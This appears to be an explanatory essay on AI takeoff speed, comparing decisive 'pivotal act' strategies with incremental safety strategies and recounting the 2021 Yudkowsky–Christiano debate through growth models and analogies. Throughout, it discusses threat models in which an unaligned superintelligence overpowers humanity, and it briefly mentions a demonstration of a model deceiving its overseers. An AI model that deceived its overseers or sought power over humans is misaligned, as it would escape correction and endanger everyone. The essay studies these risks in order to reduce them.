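# Takeoff speed and the choice between decisive and incremental AI safety strategies

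## What the two strategies are and why later AI developers matter

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI safety researchers have argued about it since at least 2008, largely because it seems to affect which strategy makes sense. Supporters of a decisive strategy think the danger from powerful AI will end only if someone takes a single, world-changing step that stops anyone from building a dangerous system. Supporters of an incremental strategy think many smaller uses of trustworthy AI can strengthen the world until no dangerous system could overpower it. The incremental strategy may look hopeless if takeoff lasts a few weeks, and the decisive one may look needlessly drastic if it lasts decades.

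The leading AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes AGI as AI general enough to do anything a human can do. MIRI is a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades. A superintelligence would substantially surpass people in every capacity, including science, business and war. Alignment is the technical work of reliably directing such a system at the goals its developers intend. An unaligned AI pursues some other goal, and an unaligned superintelligence could keep pursuing it despite all human resistance. Both schools take that danger seriously and disagree mainly about what would end it.

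### The next developer

One company's success in aligning its AGI does not make another company's system safe. Suppose a company builds an aligned AGI that follows instructions and designs useful medicines. Eight months later, a second company with less money and less patience finishes its own system without having solved alignment.

More developers would follow the second company, because the number of groups able to build AGI rises as computing gets cheaper and methods spread. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's written conversation of September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, guessed that in the best case only a very few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. After that, too many groups would have code that could destroy the world if someone turned its intelligence up far enough. He therefore thought someone had to use that period to change the situation.

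Suppose, for illustration, that *n* projects eventually become able to build a superintelligence, and each has a probability *p* of building an unaligned one that humanity cannot stop. If the projects succeed or fail independently, humanity survives all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, the chance of survival is 95% for one project, about 36% for twenty, and less than 1% for a hundred. Excellent work at the first company lowers the risk from only one of those projects.

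In this formula, a decisive strategy stops *n* from growing, while an incremental strategy lowers *p*, either by making later systems more likely to be aligned or by making the world harder for an unaligned one to overpower. The risk has to keep falling, because any constant risk, however small, ends in disaster if it is run often enough. If the risk started at 5% and halved with each new project, the chance of surviving even an endless series of projects would be about 90%. Real projects are not independent, since they copy one another's methods and therefore one another's mistakes, but the risk still has to keep falling.

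### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls a step that could stop the count a "pivotal act". Arbital's explanatory article *Pivotal act* (2015) defines it as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The horizon is so long in order to exclude actions whose effects fade. An existential catastrophe is an event that makes a large negative difference over the same period. The article originally used "pivotal" for both, but a revision in late 2021 reserved the word for the positive kind because researchers kept needing a name for those alone.

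Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that readers should take care not to stretch. A pivotal act has to make a large difference by itself, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The worry is that people will stretch the term to cover their own projects. Someone studying unemployment among truck drivers, for example, might learn that the study matters less to the survival of humanity than they had hoped. They might then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Each link may be sound, but the study is only one of thousands of good things that contribute to the final outcome, and its effect is tiny.

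The article illustrates the point with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, and dealing continues until a red ace (a good outcome), a black ace (a catastrophe) or some other card that stops the deal appears. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues.

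That last card represents a case where an AI of limited scope copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than ordinary people. In one month, each could do more than eight centuries of work on alignment. They might still fail, so the danger would remain, but the odds would be drastically different. In arguments about takeoff, "pivotal act" usually has a narrower meaning, a single action large enough to lastingly remove the danger of anyone building a world-ending AI. Under that definition, copying the researchers could lead to a pivotal act but would not count as one until they succeeded.

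The definition is strict enough to exclude some achievements that people are tempted to include. Arbital lists a cure for cancer as a case that doesn't qualify because, although it would save millions of lives, it would leave the next developer exactly as dangerous as before. The article excludes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, for the same reason.

People most often misapply the term "pivotal act" to delays. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people had begun to use the term for anything that holds AGI back by a few years or decades. A delay alone does not qualify, because when it ends, developers resume where they stopped, perhaps with better algorithms, and humanity faces the same problem a little later.

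A delay can count if it is combined with a second plan. One reader replied to Raemon that if some other plan is sure to succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then a six-year delay is enough. Another reader described a default plan in which a ten-year delay gives researchers time to solve alignment with real AGI designs to work with. Whether that plan counts depends on whether ten years would be enough. The first reader sensibly preferred acts that hold off the danger for as long as necessary, because promises to do something very new within a fixed number of years tend to fail.

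A lasting change in public opinion is harder to classify. General goodwill between nations is one of Arbital's examples of a pool with too many inputs, so a campaign that adds to it would not qualify. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technology is a borderline case in the article. If everybody able to build a superintelligence came to regard building an unaligned one as unthinkable, and their successors inherited the conviction, the change would be pivotal by the definition, which does not require force, secrecy or a machine. But it would have to reach all of them and last, because one unpersuaded laboratory, or a conviction that faded after a decade, would bring back the original problem.

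The usual illustration is much more violent. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky described an AI that builds self-replicating microscopic machines and uses them to melt all graphics processors, the advanced chips on which developers train and run AI. He was not proposing this, but chose it to convey roughly how much power a pivotal act takes and how far such an act lies outside anything politicians would now consider. The machines would have to work safely in the open air across the whole planet, which makes it harder to align an AI for this task than for the act Yudkowsky had in mind but did not name. To meet the definition of a pivotal act, the machines would also have to keep disabling new chips until somebody had a better solution, because factories could replace the melted ones.

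A decisive strategy is a plan that relies on a pivotal act or some other single step to end the period of danger. The step may be political. In 2025, for example, MIRI wanted governments to halt the development of superintelligence. A worldwide halt would hold off the danger for as long as governments could enforce it.

### What counts as an incremental strategy

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, thinks the search for such a step is a mistake. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for aligned AI to reduce the risk greatly. In the same essay, he agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

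An incremental strategy lowers the danger through many partial steps by many actors, none of them sufficient alone. This term, like the other, should be used strictly, because almost any worthwhile activity could be called a partial step. Supporters must be able to explain how each step reduces the danger, whether by making later systems more likely to be aligned, persuading developers to hold back, or limiting what an unaligned system could do. The steps together must also lead to a world in which the next unaligned AI cannot win. Raemon emphasized this second condition, arguing that many vague plans sound helpful but would not bring humanity out of the period of acute risk even if people carried out all of them.

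Christiano names three kinds of step, and a concrete case of each is easy to describe:

- A company sets its aligned AI systems to work on alignment research, where they suggest ideas, look for flaws in them and propose repairs. Christiano expects AI to do this in a small way well before it can double the pace of AI research.
- A research team uses AI to build a convincing laboratory demonstration of a model deceiving its overseers, and shows it to regulators and to rival developers who had doubted the risk. Some of them slow down or spend more on safety.
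- Software firms use AI to find and repair security holes in ordinary computers, so that an unaligned system has fewer machines to seize. Christiano's name for such unexploited opportunities is "free energy".

None of these would pass the test for a pivotal act. Each is like the card that improves the odds from 50% to 51%, and the incremental strategy depends on there being many such measures and on people taking them in time. Another reader of Raemon's post defended the strategy by comparing it to safety at a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by adding layers of defence and by keeping one failure from causing the next. A heroic team of firefighters may prevent disaster in some accidents, but most of the safety comes from elsewhere. The comparison fairly describes how the strategy is supposed to work, but it is weaker as evidence that the strategy will work for AI. Plant engineers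 have had decades of minor failures to learn from, and an opponent in the same discussion pointed out that a rule of thumb about complex systems gives no warning when a case is an exception.

### One act and one actor

Discussions of pivotal acts often confuse the number of steps in a plan with the number of people or institutions that carry it out. Arbital's definition specifies neither. Copying fifty researchers into computers would take thousands of operations, but the article counts it as one act because the best strategy for everyone would be drastically different before and after. Yudkowsky also allowed for more than one actor when he spoke in 2021 of the first "actor or actors" who build AGI. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, uses "pivotal act" more narrowly in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), for a change that one person, institution or AI system brings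 about. He calls it a pivotal process when several states and companies each contribute.

A laboratory whose AI melts the world's chips is one actor taking one decisive step. If all governments agreed to shut their largest data centres on the same day and keep them shut, that would also be a single decisive step, though nearly two hundred actors would take it. A company with a long lead over its rivals could take many partial steps alone, such as repairing software one month and publishing an alignment method the next. Its strategy would be incremental, but without the many actors that incremental strategies normally rely on. In Christiano's picture, many actors take many steps.

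The distinction between the two matters because they face different objections. One objection to a lone actor is the fear that a laboratory will impose its will on everyone else, and a treaty would address much of that fear. Another objection, to partial steps, is the doubt that small improvements can add up to safety, which applies no matter how many companies make them. A short takeoff makes both a treaty and partial steps harder to rely on, since governments need time to reach agreement and partial steps need time to accumulate.

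### A short chronology

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could improve its system fast enough to outrun the rest of the world. Christiano published the essay "Takeoff Speeds" in February 2018. In late 2021 MIRI brought Yudkowsky together with Ngo, Christiano and other researchers for a series of written conversations, including one in which Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the 2018 essay. In 2022 Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* criticized plans for one team to shut down all other AGI projects, and Christiano replied to a list of dangers that Yudkowsky had drawn up. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Contra Collier on IABIED* addressed the dispute that followed over whether the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff.

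## What takeoff speed means and how it differs from continuity

People use "fast" and "slow" takeoff loosely, to describe more than how long the transition takes. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) begins with a contrast that futurists had argued over for years, between a breakthrough within a small group (fast takeoff) and a continuous acceleration in which many people take part (slow takeoff). This contrast mixes the length of the transition with whether progress comes in jumps and whether one project captures most of it. A short transition, jumps in progress and concentration in one project often go together, but any of them can occur without the others.

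### Duration, continuity and concentration

Duration is how long a takeoff lasts in calendar time. A fast takeoff lasts from hours to a few months, with little visible change in the world beforehand. An intermediate takeoff lasts from several months to a few years. A slow takeoff lasts several years or more, and weaker AI has already transformed much of the world by the time the strongest systems arrive.

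Progress is continuous when it has no large jumps, so that a slightly weaker system comes before each new one. According to the essay *Continuity Assumptions*, this appeals to safety researchers because it means there will be systems "somewhere in between" the harmless and the deadly. Such a system might be slightly superhuman in some important field and still bad at planning to kill everyone, which would make it very useful to study. But continuity does not guarantee much time to study it. In a written conversation with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. He pointed out that a reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction did come first, but only an hour before.

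Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what people measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about that conversation, imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal about an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, AI transforms society. The IQ tripled in both years, but someone tracking jobs or weapons would have seen almost no change in the first and an enormous leap in the second.

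Concentration is the degree to which the gains go to one project rather than many. It matters to the choice of strategy because a lone actor can take a decisive step only if it is far enough ahead of everyone else.

Progress can be both continuous and very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the face is still very steep. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, explained in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that takeoff could last less than a year without any sudden kink in the curve, because the curve itself could be steep.

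A slow transition can also contain a jump. Yudkowsky cites the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. They went from not flying to flying in one day in 1903, but nobody flew an aeroplane non-stop across the Atlantic until 1919, and airlines did not fly jets across it until the 1950s. AI could likewise jump to human ability through one new training method, then take ten years of building chip factories to get far beyond that level.

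Concentration can also vary independently of speed. If governments merged all advanced AI development into one international project and let it advance cautiously for twenty years, the takeoff would be slow, continuous and completely concentrated. If ten companies used the same published methods on similar chips, they might all go through takeoff in the same three months, which would be fast but hardly concentrated.

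Fast growth does, however, magnify small leads, which is a good reason to associate speed with concentration. If every project's ability doubles every *d* months and one project is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival, the leader is more capable by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a six-month lead and a doubling time of one year, that factor is about 1.4. With the same lead and a doubling time of one month, it is 64. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study, lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces AI better at doing that research. The calculation assumes that the rival doesn't steal or copy the leader's work, and leaks could keep the gap small even in a very short takeoff.

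### Measuring takeoff by the calendar, by output and by technology

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how much time passes between a machine reaching human-level general intelligence and a machine becoming radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on this subject.

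Bostrom's slow takeoff is much longer than Christiano's, in which years, not decades, separate AI that produces economic growth of about 50% a year from AI that produces 100%. Bostrom would have called that moderate, so some disagreements about whether takeoff will be "slow" are only about the word. Measuring takeoff in calendar time also requires deciding when takeoff starts, which is hard if AI passes human ability at programming several years before it can manage a factory.

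Christiano avoided this difficulty by measuring world output, the total value of what the world produces. In his test, takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output has recently taken about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so the test distinguishes a world that has several years of extraordinary growth before output doubles in a single year from one that doesn't.

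The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles lies inside some four-year period in which output at least doubles.

The test is useful because two people can apply it without agreeing on what intelligence is. It also reveals a misunderstanding between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano described fast takeoff as growth that leaps from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky answered that he expected growth to stay at about 5% until everyone suddenly died, with no period of 3,000% growth. He would apply the test only if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. On that reading, he thought it obvious that no four-year doubling would come first.

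World output can also be a poor measure of technological change. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, warns that even a hundredfold rise in output might not reveal whether anyone could build molecular nanotechnology, upload a brain or travel to the stars. A simple example shows part of the problem. Suppose people spend $50 on manufactured goods and $50 on services that AI cannot make cheaper, and statisticians measure output by how many such baskets the economy can afford. If the goods become ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55 and output rises by a factor of about 1.8. If the goods become ten thousand times cheaper, which is a far larger change in technology, the basket still costs slightly over $50 and output only roughly doubles. In practice, statisticians update their baskets, which reduces the problem but does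 not remove it.

In 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, proposed measuring takeoff speed directly by progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the past twenty years. If AI became able to do all of their intellectual work in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields then made in each calendar year.

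On the fast view, AI first improves itself enormously within months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then takes months, weeks or days to produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI cannot improve itself so quickly until machines also do the physical work, such as making chips. Factories and laboratories therefore start to change before AI can do all of science, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are not worried about AI expect neither, and think automated science would make research only modestly faster.

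This measure is closer to what people fear than output is, since weapons are physical technology, but nobody knows how hard particular inventions are. Epoch AI complains that researchers have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but rarely about how long a given machine would take to build. It suggests choosing one technology and estimating how long it would take to build with a stated number of AI workers running at a stated speed. The answers would almost certainly differ between technologies, so an average across all fields could hide a very fast advance in the field that matters most, such as biological weapons.

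### How one takeoff can be both fast and slow

Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities (how quickly AI itself improves) from a takeoff in impact (how quickly its effects grow in some area). He measures the capabilities takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them. This includes tasks AI could automate even if firms leave the AI unused for years. Decisions about deployment and shortages of other inputs affect impact much more than they affect capabilities.

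Even without such delays, the calendar and the doubling test can give different answers about takeoff speed. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and argues that AI might have little effect on total output until shortly before it transforms the economy. In the example below, AI starts at about a thousandth of the economy and its output quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3%.

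| Year | AI output | Other output | Total | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.1 | – |
| 1 | 0.4 | 103.0 | 103.4 | 3% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 106.1 | 107.7 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 109.3 | 115.7 | 7% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 112.6 | 138.2 | 19% |
| 5 | 102.4 | 115.9 | 218.3 | 58% |
| 6 | 409.6 | 119.4 | 529.0 | 142% |

Suppose AI output quadruples each year, and AI goes from roughly human ability in year 0, when it is scarce and expensive, to far beyond human ability in year 6. This takeoff is slow by the calendar but fast by Christiano's test, because the first one-year doubling of total output begins a little over four and a half years in, about four months before the first four-year doubling finishes. If AI output tripled each year instead, the four-year doubling would finish about two months before the one-year doubling began, and the takeoff would count as slow. Neither curve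 contains a jump, so a fairly small difference in the rate of smooth growth can change the test's result.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Yudkowsky described a scenario he did not think likely, in which crude AI floods social media and persuades voters in several rich countries to open their borders and permit more housing, which doubles world output over four years. Developers then build the first real AGI, which destroys the world. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, even if the AGI went from human ability to superintelligence in an afternoon. "FINE. SO WHAT," Yudkowsky wrote, because the earlier prosperity would not have made the AGI safer.

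### A smooth change from human-driven to self-driven progress

Much of the argument about continuity concerns what happens when AI begins to improve itself, and a simple equation shows that this change need not involve a jump. Let *I* be the quality of AI, *a* the rate at which people improve it, and *b* the rate at which each unit of quality adds to further improvement. Then:

d*I*/d*t* = *a* + *bI*

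If *I* starts at zero, the solution is *I*(*t*) = (*a*/*b*)(e^(*bt*) − 1). At first *bI* is much smaller than *a*, so people do nearly all the work and quality grows almost linearly. The contributions of people and AI become equal when *I* = *a*/*b*, at time (ln 2)/*b*. Later *bI* is much larger than *a*, so AI does nearly all the work and growth is almost exactly exponential.

For example, suppose people add one unit of quality a year and *b* is 0.1 per year. AI overtakes people as the main source of progress after about seven years, when its quality reaches 10. At that point each contributes one unit a year, so progress is twice as fast as it would be with people alone. The graph shows no jump or kink there. After 50 years, quality is about 1,470, compared with 50 if people had worked alone.

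Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its improvement. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary company is from crossover, since its improvements barely speed up later ones. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its own staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast.

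The equation shows that progress can stay smooth while changing completely in character. It does not show that AI will enter runaway growth, because it assumes the conditions for exponential growth. Each extra unit of quality always adds the same amount to the rate of progress, and further improvements never get harder. Bostrom's more general formula divides the effort people and machines apply by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to *I*, AI's growing contribution would only just offset the growing difficulty, and progress would settle to a constant rate even after AI did all the work.

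When a reader put this equation to Christiano in 2021, he agreed that it was the right kind of model to discuss but called its form somewhat implausible. He usually thinks of progress as starting out exponential and becoming hyperbolic, so that each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve approaches a vertical line. He expected people working without AI's help to double the efficiency of AI about once a year. By the time AI did most of the work, a doubling might take six months, and later ones would be shorter still. In both his model and the equation, AI overtakes people when the two are about equally fast, which is the feature he cares about most. He sees no reason why AI should contribute almost nothing until it can double its ability in ten seconds.

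### How doublings can run away in finite time

Hyperbolic growth can be abrupt without being discontinuous. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on, each taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Equivalently, ability after *t* months is 24/(24 − *t*) times its starting level. It has doubled by month 12, quadrupled by month 18, and risen 24-fold by month 23. The tenth doubling, which brings it to about a thousand times the starting level, finishes roughly 17 hours before the end of month 24. Someone who extrapolated from the first year would badly underestimate progress in the second, even though each system was only slightly more capable than the one before it.

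World output would pass Christiano's test if it followed the same kind of curve, where each doubling takes half of the remaining time. Output would double in the four years between eight and four years before the end, and later double in one year, between two years and one year before the end. This is why Christiano can expect explosive growth and still call the takeoff slow. Whether it is slow in calendar time depends on when the doublings start and how long the first one takes.

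The infinity is a sign that the model stops applying at some point before month 24, and the important uncertainty is how far ability will have risen by then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what would keep growth from reaching infinity. Improvement comes in rounds, because each system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help with the next one. The length of a round is the generation time. Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into the period, as with the halving sequence above. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount, so ability stays finite.

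Growth may therefore keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually outpace any exponential but still be finite at every date. According to the study, this kind of growth is much more likely than a mathematical singularity, because chip factories and training runs will always take some time.

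Growth can be dangerously fast even if there is a limit to how short each round can get. Suppose each round doubles ability and the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but every later round takes one month. The first four finish after 22.5 months, with ability at 16 times its starting level. A year later it is more than 65,000 times the starting level. The growth curve no longer becomes vertical, but that would make little practical difference to a government that needed two years to negotiate a treaty. Growth can also be dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate. If AI made research ten times faster overnight and then never sped it up further, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

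### The neutron analogy

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. Yudkowsky replied that simple feedback loops do not develop so gradually, and compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, some of which split more atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation per neutron in the current one, so after *n* generations the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of *k*^*n*.

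If *k* is 0.999, then after 10,000 generations there are only about 0.005% as many neutrons as at the start, so the reaction has died out. If *k* is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many. Changing *k* by 0.2% changes the result by a factor of almost half a billion. Similarly, an AI that can nearly sustain its own improvement might stop improving, while a very slightly better one takes off.

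The arithmetic is correct, but the result is still continuous in the strict sense. A factor of 0.9999 leaves about 37% of the neutrons after 10,000 generations, and a factor of 1.0001 leaves about 2.7 times the original number. Intermediate results do occur, but only within a narrow range of *k*. If engineers raised *k* by 0.001 a day, they would pass through that range in a few hours. Yudkowsky complains that Christiano's word "before" suggests mediocre AI would exist for years, when it might exist for days.

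The calculation also leaves out how long each generation lasts. With *k* at 1.001, the number of neutrons takes nearly 700 generations to double. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, the doubling takes less than a second, and all 10,000 generations take ten seconds. If a generation lasts a month, as a round of AI research might, one doubling takes almost 58 years. The analogy supports the idea of a sharp threshold, but it gives no reason to expect a short takeoff unless the rounds are very short or *k* climbs well above 1 soon after the threshold.

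*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also questions whether AI has such a threshold at all. A nuclear reaction dies out if it doesn't replace the neutrons that escape or get absorbed, but a discovery is still available after a researcher has used it. Any AI that can keep finding improvements, however slowly, would therefore eventually make meaningful progress, like a patient person tinkering with their own brain. The reactor analogy could still hold for a different reason, if each discovery made the next one so much harder that progress stalled. A central issue in the 2021 debate was which of these descriptions fits AI better.

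### Why a slow takeoff can mean earlier effects

On Christiano's slow-takeoff view, AI has a larger effect on the world sooner than it would in a fast takeoff, although the word "slow" makes it sound as if little will happen for a long time. One heading in his 2018 essay reads "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He wrote that the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence exists.

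He is right if both sides agree on when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose it arrives in 2040. On the fast view, 2039 could look quite ordinary. On the slow view, world output might double between 2032 and 2036, and people would spend much of the 2030s in an economy unlike any in history.

Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous, because the two sides do not agree on the date. How quickly AI can get from useful to superhuman partly determines when superintelligence comes within reach, and in 2021 people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected the largest effects later than people who expected a fast one. On the graph he thought more accurate, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, then climbs gradually to a later peak. For example, someone who expects a fast takeoff might predict superintelligence in 2030, while someone who expects a slow one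 might predict the first large effects in 2029, most of them after 2030, and superintelligence in 2045.

The two claims are compatible, since Christiano counts backwards from superintelligence and Yudkowsky counts forwards from the present. Cotra used 2028 as the starting date for both the fast and slow views to make them easy to compare, but noted that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect it to start later. Whichever way one counts, a slow takeoff has a longer interval between the first large effects and superintelligence. If an incremental strategy depends on using AI to strengthen the world, much of that work has to happen in this interval.

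## The 2021 debate over sudden and gradual progress

Using AI to strengthen the world requires a period when AI is already very useful but cannot yet overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of autumn 2021 arguing about whether there will be such a period. They began on 14 September, when Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay section by section in a chat channel. They continued a week later with Cotra, and Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November.

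The logs are long, and each man often complained that he couldn't tell what the other was predicting. Christiano's case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one.
2. The slightly weaker AI will be able to do nearly everything the extremely powerful one can do, though more slowly or less well.
3. Powerful AI will be worth so much that many well-funded groups will be working on it, and they will already have found the cheap ways to make large gains.
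4. AI will take over AI research when it is about as fast at it as people are, so the next doubling of its ability will take somewhere between six months and a year.
5. Therefore, several years of enormous and visible change will come before any AI that could overpower humanity.

Yudkowsky granted that a slightly weaker AI will come first but thought he could infer almost nothing from this, since it might come only an hour earlier. He disputed the other three premises and doubted that the conclusion would save anyone even if it were true.

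### Most of the technology without most of the effect

Christiano thought that if an AI could turn itself into a superintelligence in a day, some weaker AI years earlier could have done the same in a month, and would therefore have got there first.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano's first exchange, Yudkowsky replied that an AI with 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later one need not have 95% of its ability, or even 10% of its impact. He noted that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also knew of no earlier company with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. These are weak examples, because Christiano was talking about what an invention could do, not what it earned. Customers favor whichever network or shop already has the most users, so a rival that is almost as good can end up with almost nothing.

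The chimpanzee is a better example, because it has most of a human's brain design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships.

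Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, not for skill at science or technology, so a small change could easily have produced a large gain in those skills. The essay compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When the chief executive finally opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI companies constantly test whether their systems are useful, so they are much less likely to miss such a gain.

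Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected humans for things like chipping flint and outwitting one another, not for nuclear engineering, yet the same brains could build reactors. Since evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he argued, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must widen its abilities enormously. AI researchers could come across a similar change before weaker AI had time to transform the economy.

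A week later, Christiano and colleagues argued about what that change was. Christiano guessed that it was mostly size, meaning more neurons and the kinds of minor improvement primates had already been undergoing. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, elephants had not become intelligent first, since their brains weigh three to four times as much as ours. He concluded that human ancestors must have had better mental algorithms, which made each extra neuron more useful. Christiano accepted that explanation of how humans differ from dinosaurs or elephants. But he argued that chimpanzees are already among the cleverest animals, and that it would be a strange coincidence if everything that makes humans exceptional had appeared only after the two lines split. Yudkowsky replied that his model did not require a major innovation after the split in the same way.

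That admission weakens the example considerably. If the important improvements accumulated over tens of millions of years, then human intelligence had a long series of precursors, and only its effect on the world was sudden. Still, that effect was very sudden by evolution's standards. The human and chimpanzee lines split about seven million years ago, a small fraction of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI research, counted from 1955, is about eleven months. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* calls the comparison forced, but a chimpanzee-level AI could hardly double world output, so a takeoff that followed this pattern would be fast by Christiano's test.

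The chimpanzee case therefore shows that a small change to a mind can have an enormous effect, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens when engineers are looking for such changes and are paid for finding them.

### Crowded fields and neglected ones

Christiano thought that large jumps mostly happen where few people are working. His example was the board game Go, in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Go programs had been improving steadily since about 1980, but very few people worked on them. In his discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's strongest Go program was about five years ahead of its competition. After rechecking the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead of the trend.

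Christiano admitted that ten years was a much larger jump than five. He attributed it to a big laboratory with a lot of computing power entering a field of small projects. Yudkowsky took it as a warning about how poorly people, himself included, foresee such things. Forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and he had not disagreed.

Both men could accept this account of Go and still disagree about AI, because Yudkowsky expected the crucial work to be neglected even if many people were working on AI as a whole. People were investing heavily in transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but hardly any of the money went to machines like theirs. Similarly, someone might spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to superintelligence before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Christiano's third premise rules this out, and Yudkowsky complained that it assumes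 everybody already knows which research will pay off.

One reader of Christiano and Yudkowsky's November discussion turned this into a more general objection. Whether a field counts as crowded depends on where you draw its boundary. "Flight" was fairly crowded in 1903 if it includes balloons and airships, but "heavier-than-air flight" was not. After any surprise, a gradualist could say that the winning approach had been a neglected field of its own. Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important industry people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes. Progress in the two approaches then looks like two fairly smooth curves crossing. This answer works well for technologies such as solar panels, which were on sale for decades before they were cheap, but less well for software, where a small team can sometimes get from an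 idea to a working system in months.

Yudkowsky also doubted that general intelligence would attract investment early enough. He imagined a manager responsible for breeding the fastest possible animals, who would have invested in cheetahs and ignored early humans. Humans stayed slower than cheetahs until they built machines, and by then they had almost taken over the planet. AI companies could likewise invest in profitable specialised systems while an unprofitable general one got close to taking over.

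Christiano thought the story was about the wrong job. A general AI might be a poor factory robot for a long time, but he wanted to know when it could replace the engineers who design robots, or the researchers who design AI. He expected AI to be valuable for research years before it was dangerous. Evolution had no similar stage, because early humans could not help design better animals.

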